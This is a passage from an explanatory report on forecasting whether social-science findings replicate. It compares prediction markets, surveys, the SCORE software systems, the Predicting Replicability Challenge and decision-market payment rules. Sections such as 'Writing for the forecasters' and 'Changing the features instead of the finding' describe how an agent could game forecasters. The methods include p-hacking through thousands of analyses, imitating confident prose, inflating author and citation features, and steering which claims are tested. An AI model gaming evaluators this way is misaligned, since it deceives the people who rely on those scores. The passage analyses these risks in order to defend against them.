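| Classic psychology (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 28 | 57% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 66% | 66% | 69% | 72% |

Across all 160 findings, the markets were right for 71%, the surveys for 67% and the constant guess for 61%. Forecasters clearly know something, but even the markets beat the constant guess by only about ten points.

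The first four rows make up Gordon and colleagues' pooled analysis of 103 findings. Market prices correctly predicted 73% of the outcomes and had a correlation of 0.58 with them. The average price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated, an overestimate of about 14 points. From these figures, the markets' Brier score works out at about 0.19, against the usual baseline of 0.25. Correcting the average overestimate would improve the score to about 0.17.

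Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.5, 28 failed to replicate, compared with 25 of the 72 priced at 0.5 or more. If a finding has an even chance of replicating, Bayes' rule implies that a low price lowers that chance to about 10%, while a high price raises it to only 67%. Some of the 25 may have been true findings that failed by chance, since two of the four projects had limited statistical power.

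That kind of luck also limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Someone who knew which claims were true would predict 96% of the replications correctly if half the claims were true and replications had 95% power, but only 73% if three-quarters were true and the power was 65%. Both cases fit a replication rate of 49%. Nobody can tell whether an accuracy of 73% is mediocre or close to the best possible without knowing the real power of the replications.

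Chandrashekar and colleagues' results were weaker. Students at the University of Hong Kong tried to replicate 28 well-known experiments in social psychology and decision-making, and 16 (57%) succeeded. The average market price had implied that 70% would. The correlation with the results was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey averages, but both figures are very uncertain because there were only 28 findings. The 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.69 for the markets and includes zero for the surveys. In the first of two rounds, the markets' correlation was 0.08. Eight of the replications had complicated success criteria, such as a minimum number of significant tests, which may have made them harder to predict. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts can complement replications but are not a strong substitute for them.

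Forecasters have done worse when the test was not a close replication of a published study. Viganola and colleagues asked forecasters about 22 tests of whether established theories applied in new settings, and both the prediction markets and the surveys were right only half the time.

### Does expertise help?

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared forecasts by 88 beginners and 98 experienced participants. The beginners were undergraduates at an American university who took part for course credit. The experienced participants were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers who had used the IDEA process before. The claims came from 100 papers posted online without peer review in the first months of the pandemic. SCORE's replicators tested 35 of these claims, 29 of them with adequate power, and 19 of those 29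 replicated.

After discussion, the average beginner was right about 69% of the claims and the average experienced participant about 61%, though their average errors were practically the same. Experience with research on research, experience with preregistration and total scores on a quiz about statistics and research practices did not predict who would do well. One explanation is that hardly anybody is an expert on topics like humour in Italy during lockdown. Another is that participants had been told to expect replications that collected new data, but only 16 of the 29 did. The experienced groups were right about 72% of those 16, but only 54% of the ones that used existing datasets.

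The study reports that both groups did better than chance, meaning better than 50%, but predicting success for every claim would have been right 66% of the time. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and neither differs significantly from zero. The study also scored forecasts by one minus the absolute error. None of the methods beat the 0.66 that someone would have scored by giving every claim a 100% chance of replicating.

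### SCORE's forecasts for 3,000 papers

SCORE was the first attempt to forecast replication on a large scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports the results. Replication Markets and repliCATS each made forecasts for the same 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues could check them against only 37 high-powered replications.

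| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, median (range) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Accuracy, median (range) | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

Each team turned its raw judgements into forecasts in several ways, which presumably explains the ranges. The Center for Open Science's press release gives success rates of 76% and 78% "by best performing metric". These match the tops of the two accuracy ranges, although the press release lists the teams in the opposite order.

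A best figure of this kind tends to overstate accuracy because someone picks it after seeing the results. According to the description of the *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset, the repliCATS team used 38 methods to combine its judgements. If 38 unrelated methods each had a true accuracy of 68%, the luckiest would typically score about 84% on 37 claims. The real methods all used the same judgements, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller. Still, the medians are a better guide to how a method chosen in advance would have done.

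Even the medians are very uncertain. On 37 claims, Replication Markets' accuracy of 73% means 27 correct forecasts, and repliCATS' 68% means 25, a difference of only two claims. The 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 57% to 85% for Replication Markets and from 51% to 80% for repliCATS. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, the interval for an AUC of 0.76 is roughly 0.60 to 0.92. These results are consistent with forecasters being barely better than a coin toss or very good. Estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points would take about 300 replications.

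The New York Times (2026) reported that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. On that larger count, the interval would be 67% to 82%, which is wide but rules out guessing. Neither interval accounts for how the papers were chosen. None of these tests would show whether forecasts are less accurate for the kinds of study that are hard to repeat.

SCORE also asked 226 forecasters about replication rates in general, before they saw any individual claims (Gordon and colleagues, 2020). On average they expected 49% of claims to replicate, and 49% of papers later did. They weren't optimistic as forecasters usually are, perhaps because they knew that earlier projects had found similar rates. Their forecasts for individual fields were less accurate. They expected economics to have the highest rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42% each.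 In the replications, education had the highest rate and economics the lowest, although the numbers of papers were small.

### What do forecasts add to the p-value?

A forecast is useful only if it improves on information that is already available, such as the original study's p-value. In Gordon and colleagues' pooled data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated (34 of 46), compared with 28% of the others (16 of 57). A rule that predicts success whenever the p-value is 0.005 or less would therefore have been right about 34 successes and 41 failures, or 75 of the 103 findings, the same number that the markets got right with thousands of trades.

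By other measures, the market prices contained more information than the p-values. Their correlation with the results was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value categories. If both are adjusted in hindsight to fit the data as well as possible, the Brier score is about 0.17 for the market prices and 0.20 for the p-values. The gain is real, but the p-values alone achieve more than half of the market prices' improvement over always forecasting 50%.

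The COVID-19 study allows a fairer test, because its market organizers used p-values to set the opening prices. A claim opened at 0.8 if its p-value was 0.001 or less, at 0.4 if it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and at 0.3 if it was above 0.01. The opening prices were right for 76% of the 29 claims, and the final prices for 69%. The correlation between prices and results also fell, from 0.47 to 0.41. The difference in accuracy is only two claims, so trading may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

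Forecasters themselves seem to rely on the strength of the evidence when they can see it. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave short descriptions of 27 findings to 233 people without a psychology doctorate and asked them which would replicate. Those who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, so a finding's plausibility is somewhat useful for prediction. Those who were also told how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time, as accurate as the researchers' surveys in the table above.

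For an organizer who wants rough scores for thousands of existing papers, it therefore makes sense to start with p-values and the field's replication rate, and to pay for human forecasts only where they are likely to change the score. Chandrashekar and colleagues also consider the p-value the more practical option, even if somewhat less accurate, because it needs no new data.

### Writing for the forecasters

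Forecasters in these studies judged papers whose authors did not expect a crowd to bet on them. But an agent whose credit depends on the crowd's forecast can learn which features make a claim look replicable and give its claims those features, whether or not the claims are true.

The p-value is the easiest feature to game. Under the opening prices in the COVID-19 market, lowering a p-value from 0.02 to 0.001 would raise a claim's price from 0.3 to 0.8. If there is no real effect, a single analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a p-value that low, so an agent that could try 700 independent analyses would have an even chance of finding one. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the search would usually take longer, but software can run thousands of them and report only the best. Forecasters who saw only that result would have no reason to suspect a search. The p-value was a good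 guide for papers by human authors partly because few of them could search so widely.

An agent can also aim for plausibility. It can make claims that nobody doubts, which are as safe here as in real replications, and it can describe its methods in the style of careful work. It can avoid surprising claims, even ones it has good reason to believe, because they will probably get a low price. The crowd would then approve of work that adds little to what people already thought.

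The repliCATS-SCORE dataset covers 4,000 claims and includes individual judgements, group scores and the forecasters' written reasons. It is meant to support research on how people judge credibility, but a developer could also use it to train a model that predicts the crowd's score for a draft. An agent could then revise the draft until the predicted score stopped rising.

The lopsided errors in Gordon and colleagues' data make this worse. Low prices reliably predicted failure, but about a third of the findings with high prices also failed to replicate, and the agent is trying to get high prices. If it can produce many claims like the ones that misled the traders, the failure rate among highly priced claims will rise well above a third. The market's 73% accuracy on ordinary papers would then be no guide to its accuracy on the agent's papers.

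Asking a second crowd would not help much, because different groups of forecasters find the same things convincing. In the COVID-19 study, the experienced participants' forecasts correlated at 0.68 with the market prices but only 0.25 with the results. Beginners agreed less with the market, at 0.35, but were no better at predicting the results.

The organizers can make the crowd harder to fool by showing it every analysis an agent ran, or by requiring the agent to register one analysis before it sees the data. They can also run real replications of some highly priced claims, chosen at random after the agent has committed itself. Forecasters then have a reason to look for the agent's tricks, because they expect to lose money on claims that merely look good, and they can learn from each failed replication which trick to watch for.

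## Can software forecast replications instead?

The repliCATS groups took 18 months to judge 3,000 claims. Researchers published more than 10 million papers in 2024, by the Center for Open Science's count. Software could score each paper within minutes of its release. The original purpose of DARPA's SCORE program (*Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence*) was to produce automated scores at least as reliable as the best human expert methods.

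### The three SCORE systems

Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, scores a paper by the closing price in a prediction market where all the traders are bots. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype. Software turns a paper into 41 features, such as its p-value, its sample size, the number of authors, the journal's citation statistics and whether the paper acknowledges funding. In the version that Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) used for *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, each bot represents an earlier paper whose replication result is known. If that paper replicated, the bot buys only "will replicate" contracts, and otherwise it buys only "will not replicate" contracts. It trades when the new paper's features are close enough to those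 of its own paper, taking the price into account. During training, the program deletes bots that lose money, keeps those that make a profit and adds slightly altered copies of them.

MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, relies more on the context of a claim. *Scoring Scientific Research* describes a plan to build a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and combine it with co-author networks, citation networks and social media. The third system, A+, came from TwoSix Technologies. It presumably analysed the structure of a paper's argument, since that is the remaining method in the published summary of the three systems.

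*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the software systems performed. Their scores matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

These two results are compatible. Suppose someone shuffles the experts' scores for 3,000 claims, so that each claim gets a score meant for another. The distribution of scores stays exactly the same, but the scores no longer carry any information about any particular claim.

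The training target may also have limited the systems' accuracy. SCORE had thousands of human judgements but few replications, so the developers built the systems to predict what experts would say. This approach can lose accuracy twice, once when experts predict the results and again when software predicts the experts. In the four older forecasting projects, market prices correlated at 0.58 with replication results. If software scores correlated at 0.5 with those prices and contained no other information about the results, they would correlate at only 0.29 with the results.

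### Why earlier results looked better

*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reported an AUC of 0.77 for a statistical model, and 0.73 on a set of replications not used to train it. The Synthetic Markets prototype correctly predicted the outcome for 89% of the papers it scored, but it scored only 68 of 192 because its bots do not trade on papers too different from those they were trained on. Tossing a coin for the rest would have given an accuracy of about 64% across the whole set.

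The most ambitious attempt is a 2023 paper by Youyou and colleagues, who trained a model on the text of 388 studies that others had tried to replicate, then used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) tried to repeat the work in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*. They found duplicate papers in the training data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is if it is trained on one copy and tested on the other. They also found that the model's predictions varied with language style, which does not cause a study to replicate. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* objects that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields than the 388.

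That objection probably applies to the other early results too. Researchers trained the models mostly on psychology and economics experiments that a handful of replication projects had picked, and tested them on similar experiments. SCORE's claims came from a dozen fields, and many came from studies that were not experiments.

### Three rounds of open competition

In 2025 the Center for Open Science started the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition with prizes of up to $15,000. Teams trained their software on hundreds of known replication results, then received new claims and gave each one a probability of replicating. According to the Center, they had the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Under the rules, each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts and only its best set counted, which makes every team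 look slightly better than it was.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of forecasts | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team did better than random numbers, which have an expected Brier score of 0.33, but a constant forecast of 50% beat them all. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that in the second round the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Someone who predicted success for every claim would have been right 55% of the time. The human forecasters in SCORE had a median AUC of 0.76, though on only 37 claims.

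Between the two rounds, the organizers released the first round's results for training. Both rounds used replications from SCORE, so the teams could learn from the same replicators, methods and mix of fields they would face in the test. Some teams may also have known how one claim from a paper turned out when they forecast another. SCORE's main report covers 274 claims from only 164 papers, so if the 262 claims in the first two rounds came from that set, many must have shared a paper. Unless the organizers kept each paper's claims in a single round, the training results would have included claims from papers in the test.

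The third round used a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Only eight of the fifteen teams beat 0.25, and some did much worse. Six of the teams were new to the competition.

### Why scores got worse in Round 3

A Brier score can get worse for three reasons, which a standard formula separates:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the claims. If a share b of them replicates, uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do. The other two terms are sums over groups of claims with the same forecast. A group with forecast f that makes up a share w of all claims and replicates at rate r adds w(r − b)² to the resolution and w(f − r)² to the calibration error. Resolution is therefore high when the forecasts sort claims into groups with very different replication rates, and calibration error is high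 when the forecasts are far from those rates.

Suppose half of 100 claims replicate. A forecaster gives 0.7 to 50 claims, of which 60% replicate, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 40% replicate. The uncertainty is 0.25, and the resolution and calibration error are both 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.25. The forecaster has some ability to tell which claims will replicate, but overconfidence cancels the benefit. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 for the same two groups would score 0.24.

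The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers them a practical way to evaluate research. If half the claims replicate, this requires a resolution above 0.05. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.20 by sorting the claims into two equal groups, one replicating 72% of the time and the other 28%.

The Center for Open Science used this split to compare the rounds. Uncertainty was nearly the same in all three, at 0.247 to 0.249, so the third set of claims was no harder in this sense. Resolution fell somewhat. In Round 2, 78% of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated, compared with 33% of those with the lowest. In Round 3, the figures were 61% and 29%. The Center thinks weaker calibration may have mattered more, because claims with very high forecasts replicated far less often than the forecasts implied.

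It suggests that the teams had got used to the replication rates of the earlier rounds, which were nearly ten points higher. That can't be the main explanation for the worst scores, because making every forecast ten points too high adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the calibration error. Overconfidence about particular claims can add more. For example, giving 0.9 to a group of claims that replicates 60% of the time adds 0.09 for that group. The models had probably learned signs of success in SCORE's studies that were less reliable in research on health behaviour.

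Luck may account for some of the decline too. A model that gave every claim a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, and had a true expected score of 0.23, would score worse than 0.25 about one time in ten on 130 claims but about one time in four on 41 claims.

The Center promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, and its rules require teams to describe their methods publicly after the competition. Neither the analysis nor the winners' methods seem to have come out by early December. Without them it is hard to know whether the best software assessed the research itself or mainly made good use of p-values.

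### People and bots in one market

Bots might forecast better when people trade alongside them. Chakravorti and colleagues tested this in April 2023 on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose results were not yet public. The bots were trained on 402 replications, and 97 researchers took part. Each market ran for 12 hours, with $500 for each bot to spend and $25 for each person.

The paper concludes that the hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed markets of bots alone and of people alone. But in its own figures, the bots alone had smaller errors than the hybrids in marketing and education, and the people alone had much smaller errors in psychology. With five claims per field, none of these differences means much. The paper lists every final price, so readers can pool the claims and check whether the prices distinguished those that replicated from those that didn't.

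| | Bots alone | People and bots |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 17 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Average price of claims that replicated | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average price of claims that failed | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Brier score | 0.249 | 0.246 |

The bots' prices all lay between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, but only 17 did. A crowdsourced, AI-assisted review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, points out that such a market behaves like a constant guess. The hybrid prices varied more, but giving every claim a 57% chance, the actual replication rate, would have earned the same Brier score. With so few claims, the 95% interval for the hybrid AUC runs from about 0.46 to 0.85, which includes 0.5, the value for random guessing.

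Fifteen of the claims also had a market without bots. Seven of these claims failed to replicate, and people alone priced four of the seven below 0.50, while the hybrid market priced all seven above 0.50. Perhaps the bots, each with twenty times as much money as a person, pulled the prices back toward their usual range and hid what the people knew.

The hybrid's best result against people alone may come from a typing error. The paper gives one sociology claim a human price of 0.23 but lists it as a prediction of success, a mismatch also pointed out in the PREreview comments. If the real price was 0.77, the average human error in sociology falls from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the hybrid's 0.424.

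### Changing the features instead of the finding

When software predicts replication from a paper's features, anyone who can change those features can raise the paper's predicted chance of replicating. In the Synthetic Markets prototype, 24 of the 41 features describe the authors, the journal and the citations. An agent could add a well-known co-author, cite its own earlier papers or choose a journal with better statistics without affecting the result of a replication.

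Wording is even easier to change. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) studied 299 replications and found that a paper's language helps to predict whether it will replicate, even after allowing for its methods, results and authors. Studies that replicated tended to use detailed, confident language, while those that failed were vaguer and tried harder to persuade. Perhaps researchers write differently when they trust their results, but an agent can copy the style without that trust.

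Suppose half of all claims replicate, and that detailed wording appears in 70% of the papers whose claims replicate and 30% of the papers whose claims don't. Software that forecasts a 0.7 probability of replication for detailed papers and 0.3 for vague ones is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. If an agent then rewrites all its papers in the detailed style, the software gives every one of them 0.7, but half still fail to replicate. The software's Brier score on those papers is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 0.5 for every paper regardless of wording.

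Recruiting 2,000 participants instead of 100 because the software favours large samples makes an agent's finding more reliable, but searching through hundreds of analyses for a low p-value does not. Altmejd and colleagues warn that their model finds correlations, not causes, so nobody can be sure what would happen if researchers changed their habits to suit it.

Software is easier to game than a crowd of human forecasters, because an agent can submit a thousand versions of a paper in an afternoon and keep the one with the highest score. MACROSCORE's developers planned from the start for their system to resist such attacks. Organizers can limit the number of submissions, keep the software secret, and calculate its input features from the raw data and a full log of the analyses. Before adopting a system, they can also test it on the same study rewritten in several styles. Every version has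 the same chance of replicating, so any difference in the scores is an error that an agent could exploit.

### When a language model already knows the result

Language models can process a whole paper, so they don't need a fixed list of features. But their training data may include the replication's result, which is a form of leakage. A model that has memorized the results of 40% of the claims and guesses the rest at random would be right about 70% of the time, close to the 73% that human markets achieved. On new claims, it would be right about half the time.

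The risk is greatest with famous studies, because a language model may already know their results. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had language models answer as if they were participants in 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a replication project that published its results in 2018. They collected 1,000 answers for each version of an experiment and counted a significant effect as a prediction that the study would replicate. At its best setting with at least ten usable studies, the strongest model was right about 8 of 11, while predicting success every time would have been right about 7. The models were small or are now old, but any model that knows these experiments might reproduce the textbook result instead of reacting as a participant would. The simulated answers also sometimes varied so little that small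 differences produced enormous effect sizes. One was 21.6, while none in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.

Researchers can test for leakage by prompting a model for a result without giving it the data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) included such a check in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models*, which covers reanalysis of existing data. Passing this check is only partly reassuring, because a model that can't produce the number may still have learned in training that the study failed.

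Another check compares a model's accuracy on studies from before and after its training data ends. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023. The model was more accurate on papers from 2024 than on papers from any other year, which suggests that its accuracy did not come from memorized results. However, social scientists often circulate drafts for a year or more before publication, so the training data may have included some of the 2024 results.

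The surest protection is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the result. The first two rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge came close, because the replications were finished but unpublished. SCORE's results are now public, so new models can be trained on them, and the same claims are no longer a fair test.

The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* goes further by using trials that are still under way. Entrants will forecast the effects in new randomized trials, rather than replications, from the researchers' published plans. The pilot has $500,000 in prizes and is due to open in December 2026, with forecasts due in March 2027. The organizers will drop any trial that shares its results before the deadline, and entrants who might know a result early have to say so. Scoring will take most of 2027 because the trials have to finish first.

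## How can forecasters be paid when most claims are never tested?

Every trial in the Prediction Tournament should eventually produce a result that the organizers can score. Most claims in Replication Markets would not, because SCORE was going to test only a small fraction of the 3,000 papers. Liu and colleagues expected even those results to take a year. Few people looked at any one claim. In the first round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six per claim.

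Traders in this position benefit from guessing which claims the organizers will test. This isn't very hard, because a team can rerun an online survey in a week, while a long-term trial of the school programme would take years. They then have little reason to think about the other claims, so the prices of those claims will carry little information. Liu and colleagues kept people interested with monthly prizes based on surrogate scores, which need no replication results, but the market itself needed a payment rule that gave traders a reason to consider every claim.

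### Multiplying the payment

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives a rule for this case. The organizers assign each claim i a known, nonzero probability p_i of being tested, then draw lots to decide which claims to test. They pay the forecaster's score divided by p_i if the claim is drawn, and nothing otherwise. Liu and colleagues suggest a flat 5% chance as a simple version, which would make each payment 20 times the score.

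The proof takes two lines. Let S be the score a forecaster expects if the organizers test the claim, and p the chance that they do:

Expected payment = p × (S/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = S

The probability p has dropped out, so the report that is best when a test is certain is still the best one.

If every claim had the same 5% chance of being tested, forecasters would still do best by reporting honestly, even without the multiplication. They would expect 0.05 × S, which is largest when S is largest. But the expected reward for careful work would be a twentieth of its usual size. The multiplication restores it, so a claim with a 1% chance of being tested is worth as much effort as one with a 50% chance.

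This works only if the stated probabilities of testing are accurate, and in SCORE the real probabilities depended on which replication teams came forward. Suppose the organizers announce 5% for every claim, but the real chance is 15% for easy studies and 1% for hard ones. Forecasters then expect three times S on the easy studies and a fifth of S on the hard ones, so they will spend more time on the easy ones. To make the stated probabilities accurate, the organizers have to draw the claims first and then test every claim drawn, however difficult that is.

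### A small chance of a large payment

A payment of S/p made with probability p averages S. Its average square is p × (S/p)² = S²/p, so its variance is S²/p − S² = S²(1/p − 1). At p = 5%, the variance is 19S² and the standard deviation is about 4.4 times S. Uncertainty about the test's result adds to the variance.

| Chance of a test | Payment if tested | Standard deviation | Chance that a forecaster of 20 claims is paid nothing |
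|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × S | 1.0 × S | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 5 × S | 2.0 × S | 1% |
| 10% | 10 × S | 3.0 × S | 12% |
| 5% | 20 × S | 4.4 × S | 36% |
| 1% | 100 × S | 9.9 × S | 82% |

In a market, the organizers can apply the multiplier in two ways. In the earlier example, Ana bought 58.5 contracts on the school trial for 32.2 points. The organizers could return her stake if they don't test the claim, and multiply both her gain and her loss by 20 if they do. She would then have a 3.5% chance of winning 526 points, a 1.5% chance of losing 644, and a 95% chance of breaking even. Alternatively, they could keep her 32.2 points in every case and multiply only the payout by 20. She would then have a 3.5% chance of a 1,138-point profit and a 96.5% chance of losing her stake. Her expected profit is 8.8 points either way, the same as if a test were certain.

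Most people would not regard these as the same bet. Suppose a trader with 100 points follows the Kelly rule, a standard formula for cautious betting that maximizes the long-run growth of the bettor's money. If the price is 0.50 and the trader believes the probability is 0.7, the trader stakes 40 points when a test is certain, but only about 1 point when the chance of a test is 5% and the organizers keep the stake if no test happens. Such a small bet will hardly move the price, so the price will reflect little of what the trader knows. Traders can recover some of the loss by spreading small bets over many claims, but they need an informed view on each one.

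Another weakness of the version that returns stakes is that a trader can owe 644 points with only 100 in its account. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the school trial, gives it an even chance, and makes the same purchase as Ana. If it had to cover its losses in full, it would lose 2.9 points on average. If it can lose only the 100 points in its account, it has a 2.5% chance of winning 526 and a 2.5% chance of losing 100, so it gains 10.7 points on average without any information. Larger bets have an even higher average gain. Keeping the stakes prevents this, but the trader will then almost certainly lose its stake. It also makes an error in the assumed chance of a test more harmful. If the real chance is 15% rather than 5%, a contract on a claim that will replicate with probability 0.4 has an expected payout of 1.2 points, so traders will buy it at any price up to 1.

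The organizers face larger losses too. Dividing scores by 5% raises their worst-case loss on Ana's contract from 100 points to 2,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit if the chance of testing a claim can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### When prices decide what to test

A lottery selects claims for replication regardless of what forecasters think of them. Organizers may instead prefer to test the claims with the lowest market prices, to find errors in the literature, or those priced near 0.50, where a result should be most informative. A set of prediction markets whose prices influence which claims are tested is called a decision market.

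Choosing which claims to test by price alone gives traders a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues explain this with a manager who is choosing between two software developers, but the same argument applies to two claims. Suppose the organizers will test only the claim with the higher price. Claim A is priced at 0.60 and claim B at 0.80, and Ana believes the right prices are 0.70 and 0.80. She can't profit from B because its price is already right. She could expect to earn 3.1 points by correcting A if it were tested, but the organizers are about to test B and void the contracts on A. So she raises A to 0.70 and pushes B down to 0.69. The organizers then test A, which gives her the expected 3.1 points, and she loses nothing on the false trades on B because those contracts are void.

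If both claims have some chance of being tested and the organizers divide each claim's score by that chance, Ana expects to gain 3.1 points from correcting A, whichever claim the prices favour. She would lose 4.4 points on average by pushing B down, so she leaves it alone. Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring formula can strictly reward honesty if some claim has no chance of being tested. Two forecasters who disagree only about that claim would expect the same payment for any given report, so the payment can't give them a reason to report different things.

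The guarantee covers one report at a time. A trader who returns to the market several times may still profit by misleading the others and then correcting them. The organizers must also be willing to carry out the random choices. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would hire the slower developer because a lottery selected that person. Replication is an easier case, since testing a claim that the organizers would not have chosen based on prices may be a poor use of money but does no harm. Testing a random sample can also help correct a cheap proxy.

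Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose a way to pay forecasters without choosing tests by lottery. The organizers get a private signal about a claim, such as a reviewer's sealed verdict, and traders forecast that signal instead of the replication result. The organizers can score everyone as soon as they open the verdict, so the choice of tests no longer affects anyone's pay and can follow a fixed rule. Organizers without a private signal could give one adviser a share in the decision's success, or score two people's signals against each other.

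In a simulation by Wang and Pfeiffer, three learning agents and an organizer each got signals that were right two-thirds of the time. After about 5 million rounds, the organizer was as good at choosing between two options as a statistical model that had all the signals. The errors in these signals were independent, but a real reviewer and the traders may all be too impressed by the same confident prose. The scheme would then pay traders for predicting the reviewer's mistake. It also fails if the person who supplies the signal colludes with the traders.

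### A decision market for online experiments

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues put Chen and colleagues' method into practice. They collected 41 social science experiments published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018 that had recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For two weeks in November 2021, 162 researchers who had a PhD or were studying for one traded on which results would replicate. Each started with 100 tokens, worth $50.

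The traders knew the selection rule in advance. The team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17. A correct share paid 1 token for the 24 studies chosen by price and 8.5 tokens for the 2 random ones, because each of the 17 had a 2-in-17 chance of being selected. The replications averaged 1,018 participants, against 292 in the originals, and the last one finished in October 2023. Traders got no money until all 26 were finished.

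| Studies | Average price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest-priced | 0.87 | 10 (83%) |
| 12 lowest-priced | 0.30 | 4 (33%) |

Neither of the two randomly chosen studies replicated. The difference between the high- and low-priced groups is large, but with 12 studies in each it is uncertain (p = 0.036). The 95% intervals for their replication rates are 52% to 98% and 10% to 65%, respectively. The correlation between prices and results was 0.51. Holzmeister and colleagues had expected about 0.67, since choosing studies with extreme prices should make a correlation look stronger.

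The result also depends on the definition of success. Traders were predicting whether each replication would find a significant effect in the original direction. If success instead means that the new effect falls in the range predicted from the original, only 6 of the 12 high-priced studies replicated, compared with 9 of the 12 low-priced ones. That criterion is easier to pass when the original study was small and imprecise. Organizers who used it to judge this market would conclude that studies with higher prices were less likely to replicate.

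An unpaid survey of the same people did almost as well as the market. Its average forecasts correlated at 0.48 with the results and at 0.90 with the market's forecasts, and they had a Brier score of 0.202, against the market's 0.188. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll may be the more practical way to choose studies. Their experiment shows that a decision market can run with real researchers and sort studies fairly well. It can't show whether the 8.5-token payments made anyone more honest, because there was no comparison market without them.

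### Authors, steerers and false identities

The guarantee of honesty assumes that traders care only about their trading profits. An author whose funding or reputation depends on a claim's price also has a reason to push that price up. In Holzmeister and colleagues' market, moving a price from 0.50 to 0.75 would have cost about 69 tokens, or $35, if nobody traded against it, and the organizers supplied the tokens. An author who expects the replication to fail might accept that loss to make the claim look more credible.

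Banning authors from trading on their own claims helps only if the organizers know who is trading. Other traders can also correct the price, and they have more reason to do so if they suspect an author is inflating it. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which traders don't know exactly what price a manipulator wants. Traders allow for the price they expect the manipulator to aim for, so that expected price has no effect on the market. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's aim can even make prices more accurate, because it makes becoming informed more profitable. The argument assumes that traders have the money and time to respond, which is doubtful in a market with six trades per claim.

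Another kind of manipulator, like Ana with her two claims, wants to steer the tests toward the claims that would earn them a profit. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people do this. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers and excluded nearly half for failing a quiz on the rules. Each of the eight rounds used two urns of 100 balls, and each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls. Participants knew the numbers and traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn. A decision maker who wanted a black ball then picked an urn, and the contracts on the other became void.

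People steered the choice only when they traded alone, could move the prices far enough, and knew that the prices would determine the choice or nearly determine it. Steering disappeared when there was one other trader in the market. Usually picking the higher-priced urn, but sometimes the other, led to more wrong choices than always picking the higher-priced one. Teschner and colleagues conclude that randomizing may do more harm than the manipulation it is meant to prevent. But their participants had about 15 minutes and eight rounds to find a rather subtle trick, for about $2.50, while an agent that trades on thousands of claims has much longer to find it.

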